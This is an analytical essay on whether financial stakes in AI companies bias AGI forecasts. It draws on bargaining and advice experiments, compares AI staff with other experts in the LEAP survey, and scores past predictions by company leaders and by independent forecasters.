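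Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment on computers. Participants who knew their side first again settled less often, but the effect was much smaller. They judged the replication a success, but they also ran a statistical test comparing the original finding with no effect, and it mostly favoured no effect. The timing effect is therefore less certain than the original experiment suggested.

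Firmer evidence shows that being given a side changes people's predictions. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) used the same case with business students, who could earn credit for predicting the award accurately. On average, students playing the motorcyclist predicted an award almost $22,000 higher than their opponents did, a gap far larger than chance would explain. The judge had awarded $30,560.

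*Bribing the Self* (Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues, 2020) used similar timing to study paid advice, which is closer to forecasting. Advisers recommended one of two investments to a client and earned a commission that depended on the recommendation. Some learned about the commission before they evaluated the investments, and others only afterwards. All of them knew about it by the time they made their recommendation, so they had the same financial reason to lie. Those who learned about it before evaluating the investments gave more biased advice, and their own beliefs about the investments shifted too.

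The bias persisted when advisers had only a slim justification for the recommendation that paid them, but Gneezy and colleagues found that it disappeared when they removed every justification. This suggests that people deceive themselves only when they can find some support in the evidence.

A jar of coins leaves little room for interpretation, which may explain why the coin advisers' beliefs barely changed. The 27 pages of testimony, by contrast, contain good points for both sides, and a reader can give more weight to the ones that favour her. In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, a review of their experiments, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) conclude that this kind of selective evaluation causes the bias.

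### Can money or a change of role correct the belief?

Wishful thinking can also affect forecasts that nobody else will act on. The economist Guy Mayraz showed people charts of past prices and paid them for accurately predicting a later price. Some also received a payment that rose with the actual price, while others received one that fell with it. Their predictions couldn't affect this second payment, so they had nobody to persuade. Those who gained from high prices still predicted higher prices than those who gained from low ones. Paying more for accuracy did not noticeably reduce the gap.

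Results like this need careful interpretation, because a stake can change what people report without changing what they believe. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) gives the example of a woman whose husband is seriously ill. If researchers pay her for correctly predicting whether he will recover, her answer may partly depend on when she would value the money most. In Mayraz's experiment, this problem probably pushed predictions in the opposite direction to the one observed. A cautious participant who already gains from high prices would want the accuracy payment as insurance against low ones, and so would have a reason to predict a low price.

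A role can affect someone's judgement even after it ends. In *Role-Induced Bias in Court*, Engel and Glöckner (2012) had 149 students in Bonn imagine they were interns for either the prosecution or the defence in a theft case. The students spent twenty minutes outlining arguments for their side. The researchers then offered them €5 for correctly predicting how real judges had decided the case, so they no longer had a reason to favour either side. Students who had worked for the prosecution were still 14 percentage points more likely to predict a conviction than those who had worked for the defence, and they put the chance that the defendant was guilty 16 points higher.

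In a second experiment, Engel and Glöckner found that the bias persisted despite a larger reward for accuracy. It arose mainly because students played down evidence that conflicted with their side. Engel and Glöckner also cite research in which similar distortions faded with time, so a long break might reduce the bias more than a larger reward would.

Telling people about the bias doesn't help much either. In earlier work that Babcock and colleagues describe, people who learned about it expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves. Asking people to write down the weaknesses in their own case did help. Among the business students, this cut the average gap between the two sides' predictions from about $22,000 to under $5,000, and the share of pairs who settled rose from 65% to 96%. With only 49 pairs, the exact figures are uncertain, but the effect was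 large.

### From students to AI companies

An AI researcher with shares in her company is in much the same position as the advisers who learned about their commission first. She knows what she stands to gain when she reads the latest results, which are open to interpretation. If a new model proves a difficult theorem but does an ordinary office task badly, she has to decide which matters more for AGI. She may choose the interpretation that favours an early date and sincerely believe it. Evidence that she is honest would then do little to show whether her forecast is biased.

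Her belief might also persist after she gives up her stake. If former employees behave like the students in Bonn, one who has sold her shares could still play down the evidence against an early date, at least for a while, so her old stake could still influence her forecast.

Most people who hear the leaders' forecasts already know that the speakers run AI companies, so the conflict of interest is partly disclosed. But listeners who know that a speaker gains from early dates still can't tell whether to add one year to the forecast or ten. Journalists could print an independent forecast of the same event beside the company's, similar to the remedy that Cain and colleagues tested. However, the researchers knew that the second opinion in their experiment was unbiased, and nobody can guarantee that an independent AGI forecast is.

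The size of the bias in these experiments can't be applied to AI forecasts. The coin advisers could gain at most $5.50 from misleading a listener, and the students in Bonn held their roles for less than 90 minutes. Founders have far more money at stake and hold their roles for years. Both differences probably make self-deception stronger, but no experiment has tested stakes on that scale.

Professionals aren't necessarily immune to this bias. Babcock and Loewenstein also studied real pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, and found self-serving judgements of fairness. These negotiators weren't randomly assigned to sides, so selection could explain part of that result.

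Company leaders also have careers and public records to protect, unlike the coin advisers, who were anonymous. Concern for reputation restrains deliberate exaggeration more than sincere error, so self-deception may account for more of the bias in AI companies than it did among the coin advisers, who mostly knew their advice was too high.

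## Surveys comparing AI company staff with other experts

If a financial stake biases forecasts, AI company staff should expect faster progress than other experts who answer the same questions. A gap between the two groups would not prove financial bias, because staff may have inside knowledge, or people who already expect fast progress may be more likely to join AI companies. But if there is no gap, it is harder to argue that money has much effect on what staff believe.

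The best test so far is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey that the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) covers the first three waves, in which 339 experts took part.

### How LEAP chose its experts

The institute looked for people policymakers would be likely to consult. It invited highly cited computer scientists, economists who study AI or growth, and researchers at think tanks. For its industry group, it invited technical staff at private AI companies that had raised at least $500 million, such as Databricks and Waymo, and people who had worked on leading AI models.

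| Group | People on LEAP's lists | Completed a survey | Share | Final group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8% | 76 |
| Economics | 773 | 66 | 9% | 68 |
| Industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3% | 76 |
| Policy | 881 | 96 | 11% | 119 |

The final groups differ from the original lists because LEAP sorted respondents by their current employer and added people other panellists recommended. Of the 76 people in the final industry group, 20 worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Another 21 worked at other prominent AI companies or had contributed to leading models. The remaining 35 came from recommendations, the computer science lists and other sources.

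LEAP pays experts about $167 per survey and offers prizes for accuracy. Its scoring rules give the best expected score to people who report what they believe, and Murphy and colleagues quote respondents' reasoning without naming them. An engineer at an AI company therefore has little to gain by exaggerating in the survey, so LEAP mainly tests for sincere over-optimism and for the selection of optimists into AI companies. It might show no gap between company staff and other experts even if the same engineer exaggerated to investors.

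### Staff answered much like other experts

Murphy and colleagues compared the groups on 14 questions, such as how well AI would do on a hard mathematics test and how much electricity it would use. Most questions covered several years, and many also required a low, middle and high estimate, which made 68 forecasts in all. The four groups form six pairs, so there were 408 comparisons. Only 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference.

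Chance alone would produce about 20 significant results among the 408 comparisons. The extra 12 are weak evidence of real differences, because the comparisons are not independent. Someone who expects fast progress by 2027 will usually expect it by 2030 too, so one unusual group of respondents can produce several significant results. Half of the comparisons also don't involve industry. Some compare economists with policy researchers, for example.

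Murphy and colleagues conclude that their results cast doubt on the popular belief that AI company employees are more optimistic than other experts about fast gains. The results also limit how strong selection can be. If everyone with an earlier-than-average forecast joined an AI company and no one else did, the two groups' averages would differ by 1.6 standard deviations, and the gap would almost certainly have shown up in LEAP.

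However, two groups with the same bias would also give similar forecasts, and many of the policy researchers work at organisations concerned with AI risk, which have their own stake in early dates. Among LEAP's respondents, 28% had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of the people it invited. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to direct resources to where they do the most good, and LEAP counted anyone whose work focused on AI safety as having ties to it. When Murphy and colleagues gave these respondents less weight, the panel's overall results barely changed, but their tests between groups were unweighted.

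### How large a gap could LEAP have missed?

Murphy and colleagues warn that comparisons between subgroups have less statistical power, so they are less likely to detect a real difference. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 57 industry professionals, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 97 policy researchers answered the second survey. We can use these numbers to estimate how large a difference between groups the survey could have missed.

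At the usual 5% significance threshold, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 2.8 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) standard deviations, where n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. For industry and economists, that gap is 2.8 × √(1/57 + 1/60), or 0.52 standard deviations. LEAP could therefore easily have missed a gap of less than half a standard deviation on any one question.

To express this in more familiar units, we need to know how much experts' answers varied. When asked about a "rapid" scenario for AI progress by 2030, the middle half of experts gave answers between 10% and 30%. If the answers followed a bell curve, this implies a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points.

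In 2026, LEAP asked experts when AGI would arrive, and a typical expert's own middle range ran from 2039 to 2065. LEAP's earlier waves found that experts disagreed with one another about as much as each was individually uncertain, so the standard deviation across experts' forecasts is probably around 19 years.

| Comparison | Detectable gap in standard deviations | Rapid scenario | AGI date |
|---|---|---|---|
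| 57 industry staff and 60 economists | 0.52 | 8 points | 10 years |
| 57 industry staff and 97 policy researchers | 0.47 | 7 points | 9 years |
| 20 staff at the five leading companies and 263 experts outside industry | 0.65 | 10 points | 13 years |

These are rough figures, but a hidden gap of ten years would be enough to change which project an alignment team should choose.

The median expert in LEAP expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American work hours in 2030, while the median member of the public expected 10%. LEAP detected this gap easily because more than a thousand members of the public took part. A survey with only 57 people in one group and 60 in the other would miss a gap of that size about a quarter of the time.

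The 408 comparisons are more informative together than individually. If industry staff had expected faster progress by a quarter of a standard deviation on every question, equivalent to about five years on the date of AGI, about 70 comparisons should have been statistically significant, but only 32 were. A gap that large on every question is therefore unlikely, although LEAP might have happened to recruit unusually cautious industry staff, which would have lowered the count across all questions.

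A gap on only a few questions would be harder to detect. Only about five of the 14 questions were directly about what AI will be able to do. The others covered topics such as investment, drug sales and how many people will use AI for companionship, and expecting AGI early may affect those forecasts less.

### An employer is a rough guide to a stake

LEAP grouped people by where they worked, not by what they owned. An engineer in the industry group may have no shares in an AI company, and a professor in the computer science group may own part of a start-up. Both cases make the measured gap smaller than the true effect of a stake. Suppose a stake makes people forecast AGI ten years earlier, and half of the industry group and a tenth of the other experts have one. The average gap between the groups would be only four years.

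Forecasts from staff at the leading companies could also differ greatly from those of the rest of the industry group without moving the group's average much. If the 20 people at the five leading companies expected AGI twenty years earlier than everyone else, and the other 56 agreed with the rest of the panel, the industry average would be about five years earlier than the rest of the panel's. That difference would probably be too small for LEAP to detect on any single question.

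Respondents also chose whether to take part. About 3% of the people on the industry lists completed a survey, compared with 8% to 11% of those on the other lists. Staff at the top AI labs, which LEAP defined as the ten whose models were trained with the most computing power, made up 18% of the people it invited but only 8% of those who responded. Murphy and colleagues gave these respondents extra weight in the overall results, but this corrects for the low response only if the lab staff who answered have similar views to those who didn't.

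We don't know which way this affects the results. A researcher who expects AGI in two years may not want to spend 44 minutes, the median time for experts, predicting drug sales in 2040. But people who think AI will change everything may be the most eager to answer questions about it. Several panellists also skipped questions because they had inside information, so some of the best-informed forecasts are missing.

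### Why company leaders sound so different

Murphy and colleagues found a much larger gap between the whole panel and the leaders of AI companies. Besides Amodei's January 2025 forecast, they quote Altman as saying that AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, agreed with a post saying that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030. The panel's median expert expected the number of white-collar jobs to grow by 2% between January 2025 and the end of 2030.

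Murphy and colleagues summarise the leaders' forecasts as human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. But they also quote a later forecast from Hassabis, who said in August 2025 that AGI might arrive in five to ten years (2030 to 2035), though he thought the early end was possible. They chose the quotations themselves rather than surveying leaders, so the most striking statements may be over-represented.

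The comparison between the panel and the leaders uses LEAP's question about three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant but rarely solves hard scientific problems. In the moderate one, it is an effective collaborator. In the rapid one, AI can do years of research in months or even days, outperform every freelance software engineer and write a prizewinning novel. The average expert gave 23% to the rapid scenario and 28% to the slow one.

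Someone could agree with the leaders and still assign the rapid scenario a low probability, because it requires robots that can fix the plumbing in any home and driverless cars that are 99.9% safer than human drivers. A datacenter full of geniuses might exist for some time before it could build either. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that LEAP's questions and the leaders' claims are not directly comparable.

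The 23% is a forecast of the share of LEAP panellists who would choose the scenario in December 2030, not quite a probability, although the first version of the report presented it as one. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a 2025 forum post, objected that an expected share of votes doesn't show how likely someone thinks a scenario is.

For example, suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance of very fast progress, in which case 70% of panellists will choose "rapid", and a 60% chance of slower progress, in which case 5% will. She should answer 31%, the share of panellists she expects to choose "rapid", rather than 40%. After the criticism, the institute changed its wording to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario.

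The wording may also hide differences between the groups, because everyone is predicting the same vote. A lab researcher who is sure that progress will be rapid might still give a low number because they expect most of the panel to disagree. However, a commenter on *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that, to get more honest answers, researchers often ask what other people will say. This could help with employees who don't want to contradict their company.

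The forum post also criticised the slow scenario for including too much progress. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. Respondents had no separate option for stagnation, so the scenarios may have nudged them towards expecting faster progress. One of the report's authors replied that respondents were choosing the best match, so "slow" also covered anything slower, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already happened. If the scenarios did nudge people, the panel's real disagreement with the leaders is larger than it looks. But every group saw the same scenarios, so this can't easily explain why the groups gave similar answers.

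Most of the industry staff who responded to LEAP probably don't share their leaders' AGI dates, and small samples can't explain this apparent difference. If industry staff as a whole had expected AGI in 2029 and other experts in 2050, the gap would have been more than one standard deviation, and LEAP would almost certainly have detected it.

The leaders' bigger stake could explain part of the difference. Leaders may also be more strongly selected for expecting AGI early, because founders are more likely to have held that view from the start, while many employees join just for an interesting job. Leaders' forecasts also partly describe what their companies plan to do.

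A chief executive's forecast also reaches investors, customers and recruits under the executive's own name, while an engineer's answer to LEAP is reported only as part of a group result. This pattern could arise because leaders exaggerate in public or because they sincerely expect earlier dates than their staff do. An anonymous survey of the leaders, with prizes for accuracy, would help distinguish these explanations.

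The panel may be wrong where it disagrees with the leaders. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected AI to score 14% on a hard coding test in 2026, and that a model scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

### What the 2026 surveys add

LEAP asked about AGI directly in its eighth wave, in April and May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that does better than 90% of professionals at almost all the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039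 and a 50% chance by 2050. Combining these figures gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 40% chance by 2050.

The panel's median date is still about twenty years later than the leaders' dates. Part of the difference may come from the definition, which is stricter than some of the leaders' definitions, and from waiting for a majority of panellists to agree.

Experts also raised their expectations of AI's importance. On LEAP's scale, electricity is an 8 and the rise of humans is a 10. Among people who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the average expert's expectation for AI by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Superforecasters, who have a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, raised theirs more, from 7.50 to 7.89.

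In LEAP's first three waves, superforecasters expected less progress than experts in 26% of comparisons and more in 4%. By the eighth wave, the superforecasters' median date for AGI was 2047, three years earlier than the experts'. LEAP recruited the superforecasters for their accuracy on other subjects, so a stake in AI companies probably doesn't explain why their forecasts moved toward those of AI company leaders.

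The institute's summary of the eighth wave groups all the experts together, so it doesn't update the comparison between company staff and others. The next two waves covered other subjects, which the institute describes in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, March 2026) surveyed employees of AI companies as a separate group, alongside academic economists, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. The employees were recruited from the organisations behind frontier AI models, so they are closer to the people whose financial stake matters than LEAP's broader industry group is. The study also fixed the problem with the scenario question by asking for each person's own probability of slow, moderate and rapid progress.

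The median respondent in every group, including AI company employees, expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and annual economic growth of 2.5%. Government agencies and private forecasters typically expect about 2.0% in the medium run, so all the groups were somewhat optimistic, but none expected explosive growth. Karger and colleagues found that differences between the groups were small compared with disagreement within them.

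A difference between groups can explain little of the variation in forecasts and still matter to someone planning research. Suppose two groups of equal size differ by five years in their average AGI date, and forecasts within each group have a standard deviation of 15 years. The difference between the groups then accounts for less than 3% of the total variance.

Growth forecasts are also an indirect measure of beliefs about AI capabilities. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about long-run economic outcomes mainly because they disagreed about how very capable AI would affect the economy, and less because they disagreed about when it would arrive. A lab engineer could expect AGI in 2029 and still forecast modest growth because she thinks companies will be slow to adopt it. Even in the rapid scenario, the experts expected growth of only about 4% a year.

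The study is therefore decent evidence that company staff don't share their leaders' most dramatic economic predictions, such as Amodei's warning that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. It is weaker evidence about AGI dates. The study and LEAP have several researchers in common and use much the same scenarios, so the two surveys could share some flaws.

Older surveys are less suited to this comparison because most of them, including those by Katja Grace and colleagues, recruited people who had published at major AI conferences, where both company researchers and academics publish. As Murphy and colleagues point out, LEAP was the first to survey computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers as separate groups on the same AI questions.

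To isolate the effect of money, researchers could ask staff at one company how much their shares are worth, then compare the forecasts of people who do similar work and can see the same unreleased models. Early employees often hold far more valuable shares than later hires. If they also expected AGI sooner, the cause could be their shares, or the most optimistic people may have joined first, so researchers would also need to ask employees what they had expected when they joined.

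## Track records of AI company leaders and of independent forecasters

Surveys can measure how far two groups disagree, but finding out which is right requires comparing their forecasts with what happened. By December 2026, a fair number of forecasts about AI can be checked this way. People with a stake in AI companies have mostly predicted that AI would change work and transport sooner than it has, while independent forecasters have mostly expected AI capabilities to arrive later than they did, especially in mathematics.

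### How to score an old forecast

Forecasts are best judged from their original wording, because small changes can decide whether they were right. In March 2025 Anthropic sent the US government advice on AI policy. In a web post about the advice, Anthropic wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". In the formal submission, Anthropic (2025) wrote only that they "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", but also that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. If powerful AI arrives in mid-2028, the "expect" forecast will have been wrong and the "will be built" forecast right. The "could" forecast is nearly impossible to score, since "could" fits a probability of 20% as well as one of 60%.

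The definition of the predicted event matters as much as the predicted date. A forecast that AI will write 90% of code could refer to one company's code or all code worldwide, and could measure lines typed or work done. If the forecaster didn't specify, a fair scorer should say which reading she is using. If no reading is natural, she should mark the claim as too vague to score, because counting it as a miss would be unfair to the forecaster and counting it as a hit would reward vagueness.

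The usual measure of a probability forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 20% forecast scores 0.04 if the event doesn't happen and 0.64 if it does, while a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

A forecast that comes true late is still wrong, but the length of the delay matters to anyone who planned around it. A team that prepared for an event in 2025 lost little if it happened in 2026, but a great deal if it still hasn't happened.

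People also remember and quote bold forecasts that failed more readily than unremarkable ones that came true. Suppose an executive makes twenty forecasts and gets twelve right. If journalists later quote six of the eight misses and two of the hits, readers will think she is wrong 75% of the time instead of 40%. Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, graded a collection of forecasts about 2025 and found that most had overestimated AI's progress. But she calls it a convenience sample and notes that people who make striking short-term predictions are more likely to expect a lot from AI. The forecasts below have the same weakness because they are famous ones, so they are better evidence of what kinds of errors leaders make than of how often they make them.

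### Forecasts by people with a stake

| Forecast | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, April 2019: more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road | 2020 | Missed by years |
| Musk, 2024: AI will "probably" be smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Missed, though the wording is loose |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, June 2024: AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible" | End of 2027 | Open |
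| Sam Altman, January 2025: AI agents "may" join the workforce and change companies' output | End of 2025 | Too hedged to score, and mostly late |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Missed, but much closer by mid-2026 |
| Anthropic, March 2025: "powerful AI" | Early 2027 | Open |
| Eric Schmidt, 2025: world-class AI mathematicians likely within a year | 2026 | Came true, or was late by months at most |
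| Musk, 2025: AI smarter than any human at anything, by 2026 "for sure" | End of 2026 | Not met, with under four weeks left |
| OpenAI, October 2025: an intern-level AI research assistant is "plausible" | September 2026 | Came true |

Musk's forecasts fit the charge of hype best. In 2016 he promised that a Tesla would drive itself across the United States by the end of 2017. When Tesla began selling robotaxi rides in 2025, it ran a small service in one city with a safety monitor in each car. The dates in his AI forecasts have also moved later. In 2024 he expected AI to surpass any single human within a year, and in 2025 he expected something stronger within two years. Investors' hopes for self-driving have supported Tesla's share price for much of this time, so he had an obvious reason to keep promising it.

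Amodei's forecast about code is harder to judge. In March 2025 he expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within a year. Taylor marked the first part false "in the relevant sense". In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* (November 2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, also judged that it hadn't come true. In June 2026, Amodei wrote that AI produced most of the code at major AI companies. "Most" may still be less than 90%, and those companies were early adopters, so he was right about the direction but too early about the date.

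Even a correct forecast of the share of code written by AI would not have shown how much faster engineers would work. Greenblatt reports that AI was probably writing a majority of the code that Anthropic's staff committed in autumn 2025, yet the staff estimated that it made them only 20–40% faster. Automating 90% of the code would not make engineers anywhere near ten times as productive, because they spend much of their time deciding what to build and checking that it works, and AI often writes code that nobody would otherwise have bothered to write.

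Altman wrote that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps, might "materially change the output of companies" in 2025. The forecast was hedged and gave no measure of success. Agents went on sale that year, and OpenAI's own researchers are a good test of whether they changed much, since few people had better access or more reason to use them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that at the start of 2026 the company's median researcher, ranked by use, made only modest use of coding agents. Until June 2026, agents ran for fewer hours in total than OpenAI's research staff worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 working days for every day of human work. At OpenAI, then, the change came about half a year to a year later than Altman had suggested.

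OpenAI did better with its forecast of an automated research intern. In October 2025, Altman said "we think it is plausible" to have one by September 2026 (quoted in Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, 2026). OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had reached the goal. It defined an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

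OpenAI met its "intern-level" target on time, and the target was hard. But the term left OpenAI plenty of room to choose the test, and someone with a stricter definition of an intern might judge the result differently. In the six months before the announcement, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours, though human interns need help too. OpenAI could also direct staff and computing power at its own target, which an outside forecaster can't do. Its success is therefore evidence that the company can plan a year ahead, but weaker evidence that it can predict events outside its control.

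Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google who invests in AI companies, made the boldest forecast that proved correct. In July 2026, AI solved the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra (Fortune, 2026). In November, a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, probably the best-known open problem in mathematics. Few independent forecasters expected either result so soon.

### Forecasts of AGI that are still open

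Anthropic's definition of powerful AI is more precise than most. It covers systems that match or beat Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use a computer as a person would, work alone on tasks lasting days or weeks, and control laboratory equipment and robots through digital connections. To make Anthropic's forecast checkable, Greenblatt proposed counting it as false if, by the start of July 2027, AI clearly can't do any of three things: run AI research almost without people, do the remote part of scientific research in most fields, and do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. He put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%, and assumed that Anthropic meant roughly 50%.

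He also worked backwards from powerful AI arriving in March 2027 to the earlier milestones Anthropic should have expected. By September 2026, he reasoned, AI should usually succeed at engineering tasks that take a person many months, and research engineers should be about five times as productive. By December, AI should have automated research engineering almost completely. OpenAI's intern, which handles tasks lasting a few days, is well short of that.

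But progress has also been faster than Greenblatt expected. METR, an organisation that measures AI agents' abilities, tracks the length of task that a model completes half the time. Greenblatt calculated that the trend would reach 16 hours by the end of 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR reported in November 2026 that public models had already reached up to 27 hours, on a newer and harder set of tasks. Greenblatt halves METR's figures to estimate what AI can do on real tasks inside a company. That gives about 13 hours, whereas he had expected about one working day by early 2027.

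Amodei doesn't appear to think that powerful AI has arrived. In PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (September 2026), he argued for slowing down to gain "an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability". His June essay implied a date between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The middle of that range is about a year later than the middle of Anthropic's March 2025 range, and the two forecasts were made fifteen months apart, so the forecast date slipped by about four months for every five that passed. This is a worse record than the comparison with his January 2025 remark suggested, but still better than Musk's.

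Yet Amodei also said in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since the summer, mainly because AI was improving itself (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree*). If he is right, a date extrapolated from the slippage so far would be too late.

Aschenbrenner had left OpenAI by the time he published his essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, and he went on to run an investment fund that bets on AI. His main forecast was that AI would do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, which he called "strikingly plausible" without giving a probability. That forecast has a year left to run. He correctly predicted that companies would spend enormous sums on computing power, and they have spent even more than he projected. He also expected models to overtake many college graduates at knowledge work by 2025 or 2026, and they have done so on many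 tests of such work. But revenue grew more slowly than he projected, and he was wrong that openly available models would fade, since the best of them are only months behind the leading companies' models.

### Independent forecasters were too slow

The best record of independent forecasts comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and experts made predictions in 2022 about AI, climate, war and disease. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions with known answers. Four of them were about AI's scores on tests, and the table shows the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome.

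| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (school competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters averaged a Brier score of 0.82 across these four questions and the experts averaged 0.58, both very poor. The experts gave the Olympiad result nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters did, but it still surprised them.

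These scores exaggerate the difference in skill, because AI did better than expected on all four questions, so the forecasters who were more optimistic about AI were bound to score better. Across the questions in their own fields, experts were about as accurate as superforecasters. Both groups were too optimistic about some other technologies. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Both groups also expected machines to capture far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did. Most participants had no shares in AI companies or hydrogen plants, so forecasters can make large errors in one direction without a financial stake.

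In 2025, experts in LEAP, a monthly survey, similarly underestimated how fast AI would progress in mathematics. Murphy and colleagues found that the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard problems, by 2030. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of the test's hardest tier in September 2026. The survey also asked about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems that include the Riemann hypothesis and carry a $1 million prize each. The median expert gave a 20% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to solve one, by 2030, and 60% by 2040, but this happened in about a year.

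A single event that happens after being given a 20% chance proves little, since one in five such events should happen. The FrontierMath forecast is stronger evidence, because AI passed the experts' median for 2030 four years early on a harder version of the task. But the errors about the Olympiad, FrontierMath and the Riemann hypothesis shouldn't count as independent. AI companies found that they could train models to reason at length about problems with checkable answers, and anyone who didn't foresee this was likely to be wrong about all three.

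The 76 people from industry on LEAP's panel shared in its error, since their forecasts were much like everyone else's. If they had foreseen the advances in mathematics, their forecasts should have been noticeably higher. Some probably did foresee them but skipped questions on which they had inside information, as several panellists reported doing.

Prediction markets and open forecasting sites did no better. A small Manifold market, *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, at one point gave a 4% chance that AI would reach 90% on the hardest tier by the end of 2026. In Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), the median of 17 forecasts was December 2035. The Metaculus question requires an AI working independently and a proof in a peer-reviewed journal, so the Riemann proof doesn't settle it yet, and a forecaster could be right about it but wrong about LEAP's question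 on the same achievement.

Outsiders didn't always underestimate the pace of AI progress. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, predicted that by the end of 2025 no single system would solve more than four of the tasks in a bet he had made about AI in 2027. Taylor judged him correct. She judged her own forecasting less favorably, because in 2023 she had doubted that AI would solve a certain kind of word puzzle by 2025, and it did.

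### Forecasts one year ahead

Forecasters did much better over a single year. In the AI Digest survey, 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, compared their median forecasts with the results.

| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
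| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

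On the four tests scored in percentages, the median forecast was on average between six and seven percentage points too low. Most of this small bias comes from Cybench. Some respondents had guessed that companies would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores because such scores would attract scrutiny.

The revenue forecast was too low by almost half. The out-of-date starting figure that the survey gave for OpenAI explains little of the error. The three companies were earning about $6.4 billion a year at the end of 2024, and their revenue then grew 4.8-fold. A respondent who knew the correct starting figure and expected revenue to triple would still have forecast only $19.2 billion.

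Almost three quarters of these respondents had some professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so they weren't neutral outsiders. They overestimated progress on SWE-Bench Verified and how worried the public would be, but they underestimated how fast revenue would grow. This suggests that expecting AGI soon didn't make them exaggerate everything about AI.

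In the survey, people who expected such machines by 2030 forecast higher test scores than people who expected them later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Similarly, tournament participants' accuracy on the first 38 questions was almost uncorrelated with the probability they gave to a catastrophe by 2100. So far, accuracy on short-term questions has not shown whose long-term forecasts are right.

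In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI, published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI automates coding and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. The group compared its figures for 2025 with reality in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace.

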